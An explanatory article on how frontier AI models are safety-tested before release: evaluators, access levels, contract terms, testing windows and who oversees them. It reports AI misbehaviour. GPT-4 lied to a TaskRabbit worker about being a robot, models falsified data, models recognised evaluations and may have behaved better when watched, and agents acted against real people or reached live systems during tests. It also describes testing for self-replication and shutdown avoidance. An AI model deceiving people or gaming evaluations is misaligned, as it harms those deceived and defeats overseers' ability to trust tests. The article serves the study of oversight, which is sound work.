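# Safety testing of frontier AI models: who runs the tests and who oversees them

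## What is tested, who tests it and what oversight means

A pre-deployment test is a safety test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model done before the developer releases it to the public. The models discussed here are frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. The cutoff is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets it at one year behind the state of the art, so a model stops counting as a frontier model as newer ones overtake it.

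Developers run such tests because a capable model might help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and because it might lie unprompted or exceed its instructions. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer that finds strong hacking or biology skills may train the model to decline certain requests, and one that finds bad behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release. Developers may test and fix a model several times before deciding whether to release it.

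### One test from start to finish

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was preparing to release a model named GPT-5.6 Sol and gave early access to SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio wanted to know how much the model could help a person misuse biology.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests run after OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous biological queries. SecureBio gave the model four sets of difficult questions from biology research and laboratory work, and compared its scores with those of experts holding doctorates. The model outscored every expert on every set. On World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 68%, about nine percentage points above OpenAI's previous flagship. SecureBio then gave it three sets of practical computer tasks. In one, the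 model had to rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone, and it recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. SecureBio's own virologists and molecular biologists also questioned the model directly. They concluded that it gave experts meaningful help, though a human still had to supply judgement.

OpenAI released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on June 26, 2026. SecureBio tested the safeguards only after that release, using both harmless and high-risk requests. The model answered 99% of the harmless requests, and the safeguards stopped only some of the high-risk ones. A staged release like this blurs the line between testing before and after deployment, because some customers already had the model when this part of the assessment began.

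A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular point in its training. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and published results for the one that it says was "stated to be the representative launch candidate". Which checkpoint an evaluator receives matters because a model can change before release, and the evaluator may have to take the developer's word that the tested version resembles the final one.

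A helpful-only model is a version trained to answer every request. SecureBio calls it "railfree". The public never gets this version, but testers use it because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the work, and an attacker who gets around the refusals gets the underlying ability. For example, the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol refused one hazardous design task outright, whereas the helpful-only version set a new high score on it.

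### Ability, behaviour and safeguards

SecureBio's question sets and practical tasks tested ability, meaning what the model can do when someone wants it done. Its final exercise tested safeguards, meaning whether the protections around that ability hold. Some of those protections are outside the model. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, distinguishes the model, which is the trained neural network, from the system, which is the model plus its user interface, safety filters and other parts. The model includes trained refusals but not filters, so a test with the filters switched off cannot show how well the finished product is protected.

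Behavioural tests examine what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Apollo Research, an external evaluator, placed OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in a simulated research job and checked whether it would falsify data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment (whether it pursues what its developers intend).

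Ability tests have a different weakness in that they can underestimate a model. OpenAI treats its own ability scores as a lower bound because better prompting, further training or longer runs could bring out skills that the testers missed. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one.

A high ability score does not by itself stop a release. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, the first of its models to do so, and released it with stronger safeguards. After the ability result, the case for release depended on showing that those safeguards were adequate. A reader who sees only that a model "passed" or "failed" therefore needs to know which kind of test is meant.

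Testing methods also vary. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's testing institute, UK AISI, lists automated question sets, multi-step tasks in which the model uses software tools, red teaming (experts probing the model by hand) and studies of whether people do better on a task with AI than with existing tools such as internet search. Automated tests can finish within a few days, but full red teaming and human studies can take several weeks, so the time a developer allows limits which questions an evaluator can answer.

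### What an evaluator can see

Evaluators also differ in how far they can look inside a model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels.

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send requests and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but nothing inside the model.
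- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or the responses of its safety filters. It can also include further training on the evaluator's own data.
- **White-box access** opens all the internals, and the evaluator can retrain the model towards an objective of its own choosing.

Charnock and colleagues count access to checkpoints and helpful-only models as black-box, because an evaluator can have either and still see only outputs. By that definition, all the access SecureBio describes receiving for GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box. Four private organisations that attacked Astra's safeguards had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, with feedback on which stage had blocked a request. They found no bypass that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

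Evaluators can draw firmer conclusions when they have deeper access to a model. Sampling outputs cannot cover the enormous range of possible inputs, and some dangerous abilities appear only when an evaluator alters the model itself. Deeper access also creates security risks, because an evaluator who can reach the internals could leak trade secrets or, in an extreme case, misuse the model. Charnock and colleagues think that technical, legal and physical controls can probably contain these risks, and note that other industries use such controls routinely.

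The public sees much less than any evaluator. Its main source is the system card, which the developer writes and publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. The card often summarises the findings of external evaluators. Where disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report alongside the card so that nobody takes its findings out of context. Researchers can also study the cards without access to the models. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre at Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was.

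### The five kinds of tester

Most of the tests in the Astra system card are in-house tests, run by staff of its developer, OpenAI. Anthropic's staff likewise made the risk judgements for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. In-house testers can use material that outsiders rarely get. OpenAI's staff, for example, replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks to compare Astra's conduct with that of its predecessor. But they also have a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer competing on speed and market position must also decide when its own product is too risky to sell, and that its safety staff may come under pressure to approve it early.

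An external evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests its models or checks its safety claims. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, surveyed pre-deployment testing. One entry in the survey lists nine external evaluators, most of which work on a particular danger.

Government institutes are one group of testers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), successor to the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 the two jointly assessed the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and UK AISI reported that it trailed the leading closed American models. Such institutes can draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack, but UK AISI has no legal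 power to compel a company to share an unreleased model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In October 2026 it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon under voluntary agreements, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. A month earlier, it had written that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

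Non-profit evaluators include SecureBio and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Among other things, METR examines how far models can automate AI research. Anthropic rated the risk from such automation as low for Claude Fable 5.1 and said METR's testing was consistent with that rating.

Commercial evaluators sell testing or security services. The security company Irregular tested Astra's hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan tested whether hostile instructions hidden in outside material could divert the model from its task. Since September 2026, the consulting firm Accenture has had an agreement to supply Anthropic with embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access much like an employee's.

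University groups are the hardest to classify. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that academics can act as evaluators without belonging to an evaluation organisation. But in the Astra system card, they contribute mostly indirectly. An academic collaborator gave OpenAI unpublished laboratory measurements, which OpenAI's staff turned into a test of biological prediction. OpenAI also used ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking problems. Supplying test questions is useful, but it gives a university group no say in how the developer runs the test or interprets the score.

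### Three meanings of oversight

When a company announces that its testing had independent oversight, it may mean oversight of the model's release, the conduct of the test or the tester. Good oversight of one can hide a lack of oversight of another, so every arrangement in the following sections is assessed on all three.

**Who oversees the release?** For Astra, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advised on whether the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decided. External evaluators supplied evidence but had no vote. Governments that test by agreement have no vote either. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, UK AISI does not approve or ban models. In 2024, UK AISI considered the science too immature for independent tests to certify a model as safe.

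**Who oversees the test?** A test of dangerous abilities can do damage, so someone has to check the test environment, watch the runs and stop them if necessary. When OpenAI set Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, its experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but the rules barred them from giving the model any ideas. Responsibility is less clear when two organisations share a test. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic's models reached the live systems of other organisations in three incidents, which Anthropic traced to a misunderstanding with Irregular that had left test machines connected to the internet. Government tests carry the same risk. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after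 AI agents took action against real people during one of them. It resumed most of its testing only after it had tightened internet access and introduced real-time monitoring.

Overseeing an evaluator means checking that it is competent and free of the developer's influence. Evaluators mostly do this checking themselves. SecureBio, for example, follows AEF-1, a standard of minimum conditions that it helped the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, draw up. Under its own rules, SecureBio refuses funding that depends on the results and discloses any other funding. Developers see its reports before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove unfavourable findings.

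Self-imposed rules do make some facts public. NPR reported that outsiders learned from an AEF-1 disclosure that SecureBio had four business days with Astra. The agreement was for five, and according to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. But disclosure did not get SecureBio more time, and no outside body enforces the standard. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation, modelled on the US board that supervises the accountants of listed companies. They also propose a scale of assurance levels for how much confidence an audit deserves.

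## The first outside tests, 2023 and 2024

In the first half of 2023, a small team called ARC Evals tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release. The team belonged to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, and later became METR. On its website at the time, ARC Evals called its work early-stage and experimental, and said it had not yet completed what it would consider an authoritative evaluation of any model.

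The team was mainly looking for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to keep itself running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make copies of itself. ARC Evals thought that showing a model could not do this might be a simple way to argue that it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Existing benchmarks were little help because they consisted mostly of multiple-choice questions and short programming problems, whereas replication would take many steps in the real world.

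### What ARC Evals could and could not test

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC Evals connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The team wanted to find out whether this program, starting with a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model provider, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. They broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding the model's traces and hiring people for small jobs through the website TaskRabbit.

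In one TaskRabbit run that became famous, the model asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model, which had been told to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model came up with the lie itself, but the episode is weaker evidence of independent action than it sounds. ARC Evals explained in its notes that the team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher typed and clicked at the model's command.

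Overall, ARC Evals found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of replicating by itself.

This conclusion had two large gaps. ARC Evals received several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune them (train them further) for its tasks. It also did not receive the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better. Weakness in those areas had helped hold the earlier versions back. OpenAI acknowledged that no one could reliably judge what GPT-4 could do until ARC Evals had tested the released version and done its own fine-tuning, but it released the model anyway.

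Researchers supervised the test itself fairly closely. In the workflow ARC Evals described, they let the model carry out an action only if it was safe and legal, and otherwise simulated the result. If the model wrote an email, for example, the team intercepted it and a researcher replied. The TaskRabbit worker, however, was a member of the public who evidently did not know an AI was giving the instructions.

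*Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* describes the panel that ARC Evals appointed to supervise its own work. The panel could advise on the experiments with the greatest potential for harm and criticise the team in public, but its advice was not binding. ARC Evals believed that a developer should not decide alone whether to deploy a model that carried a significant risk of global catastrophe, but it had no say over the release of GPT-4.

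Less has been published about ARC's work with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) does not specify which version of Claude ARC's team examined. It reports that Anthropic had expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but that the work required significant scientific and engineering support, and that full-time assistance to ARC drew resources away from Anthropic's own evaluations.

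Secrecy also made testing harder. Evaluators usually withhold details of their tests, because a developer who knew them could prepare the model. But when Anthropic read the final report, it realised that it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour had it known more about the method. Getting a model to perform near its limits is hard, and most of the people who knew how to do it worked for AI companies. The test may therefore have underestimated the model, partly because ARC was protecting its independence. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) later addressed the general problem that developers want to keep their models private while evaluators want to keep their tests private. The paper argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially badly, and explores cryptography and specialised hardware as remedies.

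### The promises of 2023

In June 2023, Anthropic told the US government that nobody yet had a robust and comprehensive process for evaluating advanced AI. It made the statement in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), a response to a public consultation on how to hold AI developers accountable.

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) counts eight pledges, none of them binding. In the first, according to *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) by the law firm WilmerHale, the companies agreed to internal and external red teaming of their models for misuse, societal risks and dangers to national security, including biological and cyber risks.

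The commitments were a real but narrow change in what companies said they would do. According to a legal summary published by JD Supra, they applied only to generative models more powerful than the then-current industry frontier, which left out everything already on the market. The summary also describes the testing as "internal and/or external", a looser reading than WilmerHale's that would let a company keep its word without any outside testing. Even on WilmerHale's reading, the commitments did not specify how much time or access outside testers would get. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House called the commitments a critical step and promised further action.

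Governments and AI companies discussed safety testing on November 2, 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants in the session as ten countries, the European Union, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China was not among them. According to a UK government press release (2023), the participants agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models for harmful capabilities. They also agreed that governments have a role in ensuring that external testing happens, so that responsibility would no longer rest solely with the companies. The governments aimed to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where relevant and work towards common standards.

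*Red teaming and model evaluations*, a statement Anthropic prepared for the summit, describes the outside scrutiny the company already had from ARC, from Stanford University's benchmarking project HELM, and from a contractor that examined misuse relevant to national security. These kinds of scrutiny were very different. HELM ran standard questions on many companies' models through an ordinary programming interface, and Anthropic complained that HELM's format gave a misleading impression of Claude's performance.

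### Were companies using external evaluators at all?

After Bletchley, news reports and British government announcements suggested that the companies had committed to giving UK AISI their models before release. In 2024, a critic who had been tracking the companies' safety practices disputed this, having found no specific commitment in the summit statement. The critic also argued that companies were hardly using external evaluators.

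The main evidence was that METR seemed to have had no special access to unreleased models since the tests of GPT-4 and Claude 2, although many people in AI safety assumed it had standing arrangements with the big developers. At first, the critic found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release. This was Google DeepMind's work with UK AISI, which seemed minimal.

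Readers then pointed to a counterexample, and the critic added it. Google had given several outside groups black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for a number of weeks. The groups came from universities, civil society and business. They designed their own methods and could turn the safety filters down or off. Some worked on the testing full-time, others for one to three days a week. Google paid them, and they regularly presented their work to its staff for feedback.

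OpenAI also used outside testers. It recruited more than 50 experts for GPT-4, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and more than 100 people from 29 countries for GPT-4o, according to the *GPT-4o System Card*. The GPT-4o testers tried successive versions of the model in four phases between March and June 2024. In the first three phases, they used a tool that OpenAI supplied.

Whether this refuted the complaint depends on what counts as external evaluation. The critic distinguished it from red teaming, in which a company typically invites individual experts to probe a model for perhaps ten hours each. An evaluation organisation brings tests that may have taken thousands of hours to develop, and staff who specialise in drawing out a model's abilities. Red teaming can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but the company chooses the experts, and its choice affects what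 they find. OpenAI acknowledged that its experts for GPT-4 mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the selection probably favoured risks that already worried academics and AI firms. The evidence from 2023 and early 2024 fits the narrower complaint, that companies seldom gave unreleased models to organisations with their own prepared tests, much better than the stronger claim that they kept outsiders away altogether, which was wrong.

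Defenders of the companies cited practical problems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. A person at one laboratory reportedly said that external evaluators were very slow and that the company's own staff were far better at bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic's experience with ARC somewhat supports both points.

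But someone who had worked on the evaluators' side of that collaboration blamed much of the trouble on ordinary causes. Anthropic was overhauling its computer systems while the evaluators needed the model to stay online, and both organisations were growing so fast that their contact people kept changing. Such difficulties should shrink with practice. The same person proposed that once ten people at a company could use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too. Others close to METR argued that companies' willingness to share was a bigger obstacle than evaluators' lack of staff or skill. They said some useful oversight needed little labour, such as reviewing a company's test plans or placing a METR employee inside the company to observe.

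Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, likewise wrote that external evaluators faced significant constraints on access. The complaint was about whether anyone outside the companies could tell if more access would have changed a release decision in 2023 or 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now. None of this evidence shows that it would have.

### Government institutes begin testing

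In 2024, government institutes and private evaluators gained some of the access that the critic had found missing. UK AISI wrote that since November 2023 it had reported its tests of four language models from major companies, run several pre-deployment tests and signed a memorandum with its American counterpart.

UK AISI wanted more access than ARC Evals had received. It wanted the helpful-only model as well as the one intended for release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. It also wanted regular technical discussions with the company's staff, including access to their own test results. That would ease the problem Anthropic had described, that evaluators didn't know a model as well as its developer did. To protect its tests, UK AISI suggested that companies guarantee not to log what its evaluators typed.

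Time was also limited, so UK AISI sorted its tests into three tiers. Automated tests came first and took one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. If they suggested a worrying increase in ability, staff spent another one to two weeks on manual work and some expert probing. Only a large jump in ability led to the slowest methods, which were full red teaming and perhaps human studies. The first tier is the weak point because if an automated test misses a dangerous ability, staff don't run the deeper test that might have found it. UK AISI listed this as an open scientific question. It was also considering doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, though it did not yet know how to define "similar".

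UK AISI took some precautions against its own haste and bias. Before receiving a model, its staff wrote down their methods, scoring rules and the general form of the claims they expected to make, and had the plan reviewed. This practice, called preregistration, makes it harder to choose a convenient interpretation after seeing the results. Research directors and external advisers gave feedback. Each company and each pre-deployment test had a code name, and only people on a named list could see the sensitive material. These checks were sensible, but the institute designed and ran them itself.

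OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce, in August 2024. According to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*, the agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after release, for testing and for work on reducing risks. They were a clear advance on the previous year's promises because each named a company, a tester and a stage at which testing could happen, but they were voluntary.

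The two institutes' first published results from working together covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls the work a joint evaluation. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes it more exactly as "separate but complementary tests" run in parallel. The institutes examined biological and cyber abilities, software development and safeguards, but gave only the American results for biology. Two teams running their own tests are less likely to miss the same problems, but only where both report their results.

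The institutes tested the model before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024, but did not publish their findings until November 19, four weeks later. Outsiders therefore saw the findings too late to question the release before it happened. A high-level overview summarized each area, and a longer technical report gave the detail.

Private evaluators also became more involved. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes testing OpenAI's o1 before its public release. Apollo published its own paper with fuller explanations and additional results, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's system card. It was also expanding its work with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and starting partnerships with Amazon and Microsoft. Most of Apollo's funding came from donations by foundations and individuals, but some came from contracts with governments and AI companies. It was still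 looking for long-term donors, and its leaders complained that fundraising took up much of their time. An evaluator in that position has some reason to keep its commercial clients happy, even if nobody asks it to soften a finding.

### Scale AI and the limits of voluntary testing

In February 2025, the US institute authorised Scale AI as the first outside company to evaluate models on its behalf. Scale AI's main business was supplying training data to AI developers. Its research arm and the institute would design the tests together, and Scale AI would carry them out. The company argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own expensive testing facilities and would probably still fail to meet demand.

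The arrangement opened testing to developers of any size, but it was not a substitute for the kind of test ARC Evals had attempted. Scale AI mentioned plans to test mathematics, reasoning and AI coding, and compared the tests to those of students' readiness for college. Such scores help track progress but provide little direct evidence of whether a model could assist an attack or escape supervision. Scale AI also had a possible conflict of interest, because it sold training data to the industry whose models it would test.

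At the start of 2025, before governments gained their later powers over testing, neither American nor British law required a developer to give an unreleased model to an external evaluator. A company could decline to sign an agreement with either institute, or allow a test and still release the model whatever the evaluator found. Under the new American route, Scale AI let each developer choose whether to share its results with the US institute.

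## Contracts, access and testing time in 2025

No law yet set the terms of outside tests, so each developer set them by contract. In November 2025, OpenAI published some of its terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, which describes how the company used outsiders and ends with excerpts from the agreements they signed.

### Three kinds of outside work

OpenAI divides outside testing into independent evaluation, review of its methods and probing by subject experts. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own tests to a particular ability or risk. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, these teams examined long autonomous tasks, hacking, laboratory planning, and scheming, in which a model covertly pursues an aim of its own. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, some of its own results and versions with fewer safeguards. Several teams could also read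 the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Without it, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether a model can't do a task or is failing on purpose.

Experts can probe a model without a test suite. OpenAI asked a panel to try their own biological scenarios on helpful-only versions of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. The panel scored how much the model would help an expert compared with a novice. This method brings in practical knowledge that fixed questions miss, but the judgement about novices is still an expert's estimate.

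OpenAI chose to have outsiders review its testing methods for gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) anyone can download. An attacker can retrain such a model, and the developer can't recall it. OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b for harmful purposes before release, to see whether it could reach the "High" level of biological or cyber ability in the company's risk framework. OpenAI argued that few outsiders had the equipment or expertise to repeat this experiment, so they would contribute more by criticising it.

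METR (2025), one of the reviewers, had a narrow brief. A recommendation counted only if it concerned the testing of dangerous abilities, bore on catastrophic risk and was feasible within 14 business days. An earlier version had also covered safeguards. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The transcripts it first received came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model on which the company had tried out the method.

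METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR counted eight, apparently because it considered one only partly addressed. An earlier model, o3, had beaten the experts on every biology test but one of the four, ProtocolQA, which made that test especially important in deciding whether to rate a model High. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version because the old one had overestimated performance.

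OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to state clear criteria for rating a model High. It first replied that it made a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or the procedure for setting them. OpenAI reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High. Although METR could help improve the tests, it had no way to check the thresholds OpenAI applied to the results.

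### What the contracts contain

OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and differences in their vocabulary suggest that they come from more than one agreement. A given evaluator may therefore have agreed to only some of these terms.

The confidentiality clause covers anything about OpenAI's business, products or research that the evaluator learns through the work. It also covers the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's own work product, so test results are OpenAI's confidential information even if the evaluator designed, ran and scored the test. Information is exempt if it is already public, if the evaluator already had it, or if the evaluator got it from someone else who was free to share it.

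A separate clause allows publication for research and education if the use is non-commercial, the text discloses no confidential information without permission, and OpenAI approves it in writing beforehand. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause as printed does not limit it to those two grounds or set a deadline for an answer. Because OpenAI can withhold approval until a passage is removed, the clause in practice gives it a redaction right, meaning a contractual power to remove material from an evaluator's report before publication.

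Releasing a model lifts only some of the limits on publishing test results. The publication clause treats the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential. That term covers any model, version or snapshot still unreleased when the evaluator proposes to publish, so the finished model's outputs leave this category once it is public. Early checkpoints and helpful-only models are usually never released, so the clause, read literally, keeps results from them confidential even after the finished model is public. The evaluator still needs written approval to publish results from the public version, because the approval requirement covers all its work product.

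Another excerpt, which refers to researchers, is less restrictive. Researchers who test a generally available version can put the results in a non-commercial publication without approval. Most other information stops being confidential two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets. The evaluator may also disclose what a law or court order requires, provided it tries to limit the disclosure.

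OpenAI offers all its evaluators compensation, as fees, free use of its models or both, and says that no payment depends on the findings. Some evaluators decline payment. METR, for example, takes no money for its evaluations, though it accepts access and usage credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Declining fees removes one source of pressure, but METR still depends on the companies for access to their next models.

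### When an evaluator finds a problem

Suppose an evaluator discovers, two weeks before launch, that a helpful-only checkpoint can do something dangerous. The evaluator can tell OpenAI everything immediately, but the publication and confidentiality clauses prohibit it from telling a government institute, another evaluator or a journalist without OpenAI's written consent. The excerpts contain no exception for urgent danger, so an evaluator that thinks OpenAI is about to make a serious mistake can argue with the company and make any disclosures required by law.

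After the launch, an evaluator that wants to publish can submit a report on the checkpoint and wait for approval, or repeat the test on the public model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that evaluators who test a deployed model independently may publish without approval. But the public model's refusals may make it impossible to reproduce a finding about underlying ability. If OpenAI cancels the launch, there is no public model to test, and the evaluator must get permission to publish or, under the more generous excerpt, wait two years.

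METR's review of gpt-oss is a milder example of the approval process. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to show how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considered the content of drafts confidential. METR complied, reported the edit in a footnote and said that its conclusions had not changed. Readers know roughly what was removed because METR chose to mention it and OpenAI allowed the footnote.

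### How long evaluators had

According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and UK AISI had at most a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it on September 29, 2025. Their paper gives the time as less than a week in one place and one week in another. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* supports this for UK AISI, which received an early snapshot on September 22, five working days before the release. The card's section on outside testing gives no starting date for Apollo.

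Both organisations called their findings preliminary. UK AISI found that the snapshot said unprompted that it was being evaluated 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo recorded no strategic deception by the snapshot, while comparison models deceived in up to 12% of cases on some tasks. Apollo could not rule out that the snapshot behaved well partly because it recognised the tests.

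Anthropic's own staff could take that question further because they could alter the model's internals. When they suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some scenarios but never exceeded that of earlier Claude models. This was more informative than anything the outsiders could do with their access. UK AISI also built its tests partly on a tool and a scenario from Anthropic, which presumably saved time but made the method somewhat less independent.

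Disclosed testing windows for other models in 2025 were mostly one to three weeks. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen gathered these figures with an AI model and spot-checked the results. METR had seven days with a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 and did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported 15 days and METR three weeks, which may be the same period counted in working days. In November, UK AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5, and CAISI had a week and spent at least two or three days of it on red teaming. Many developers disclosed no window, so these figures may not be typical.

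The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that with three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. A longer window also gives the developer more time to change the model, so evaluators would need updated checkpoints too.

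Short testing periods also leave evaluators dependent on what the developer tells them. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 42 minutes, and judged that similar models developed over the next six months would pose little risk of replicating themselves or greatly accelerating AI research. That judgement rested partly on assurances from OpenAI, including that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide bad reasoning and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and said it had assumed they were true without verifying them.

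An evaluator with too little time can refuse to reach a conclusion, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo said the necessary experiments would have taken too long, and Anthropic still released the model.

### What developers told the Future of Life Institute

For its AI Safety Index, which rates companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute asked developers about outside testing. The table summarises the entries in the edition that covered GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

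| Developer and model | Evaluators named | Deepest access reported | Longest access before release | Publication terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo | Pre-release snapshots | UK AISI from September 22 | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including UK AISI, CAISI and METR | Helpful-only model | Two to three weeks | Approval needed for pre-release results |
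| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | Model with safety filters off | Three to five weeks | Company staff write internal reports |
| xAI, Grok-4 | None | Helpful-only or base model | More than five weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Helpful-only or base model | Not stated | No approval needed after release |

The Future of Life Institute found no mention of such testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Of the five developers in the table, only xAI reported a window that clearly exceeded 20 business days. But xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask them how they used the time or whether the company redacted their findings.

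Anonymity is a problem at Google DeepMind too. The evaluators chose their own methods, were paid for their time, and then gave the company their data and analyses. Google's staff rated the severity of the findings and wrote the reports, so readers see the outsiders' work only through the company's judgement of it. OpenAI named its nine evaluators but kept the final say over what appeared in the system card. One of them was the red team of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

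Z.ai's terms appear to be the most permissive, with no limit on queries and no need for the company's approval to publish. But its evaluator is subordinate to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, so not needing the company's approval is weak evidence that the evaluator can publish whatever it finds. In the July survey a few months earlier, the company, then called Zhipu, declined to identify its evaluators and selected four publication arrangements, some with company review and some without. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing of the model then under review.

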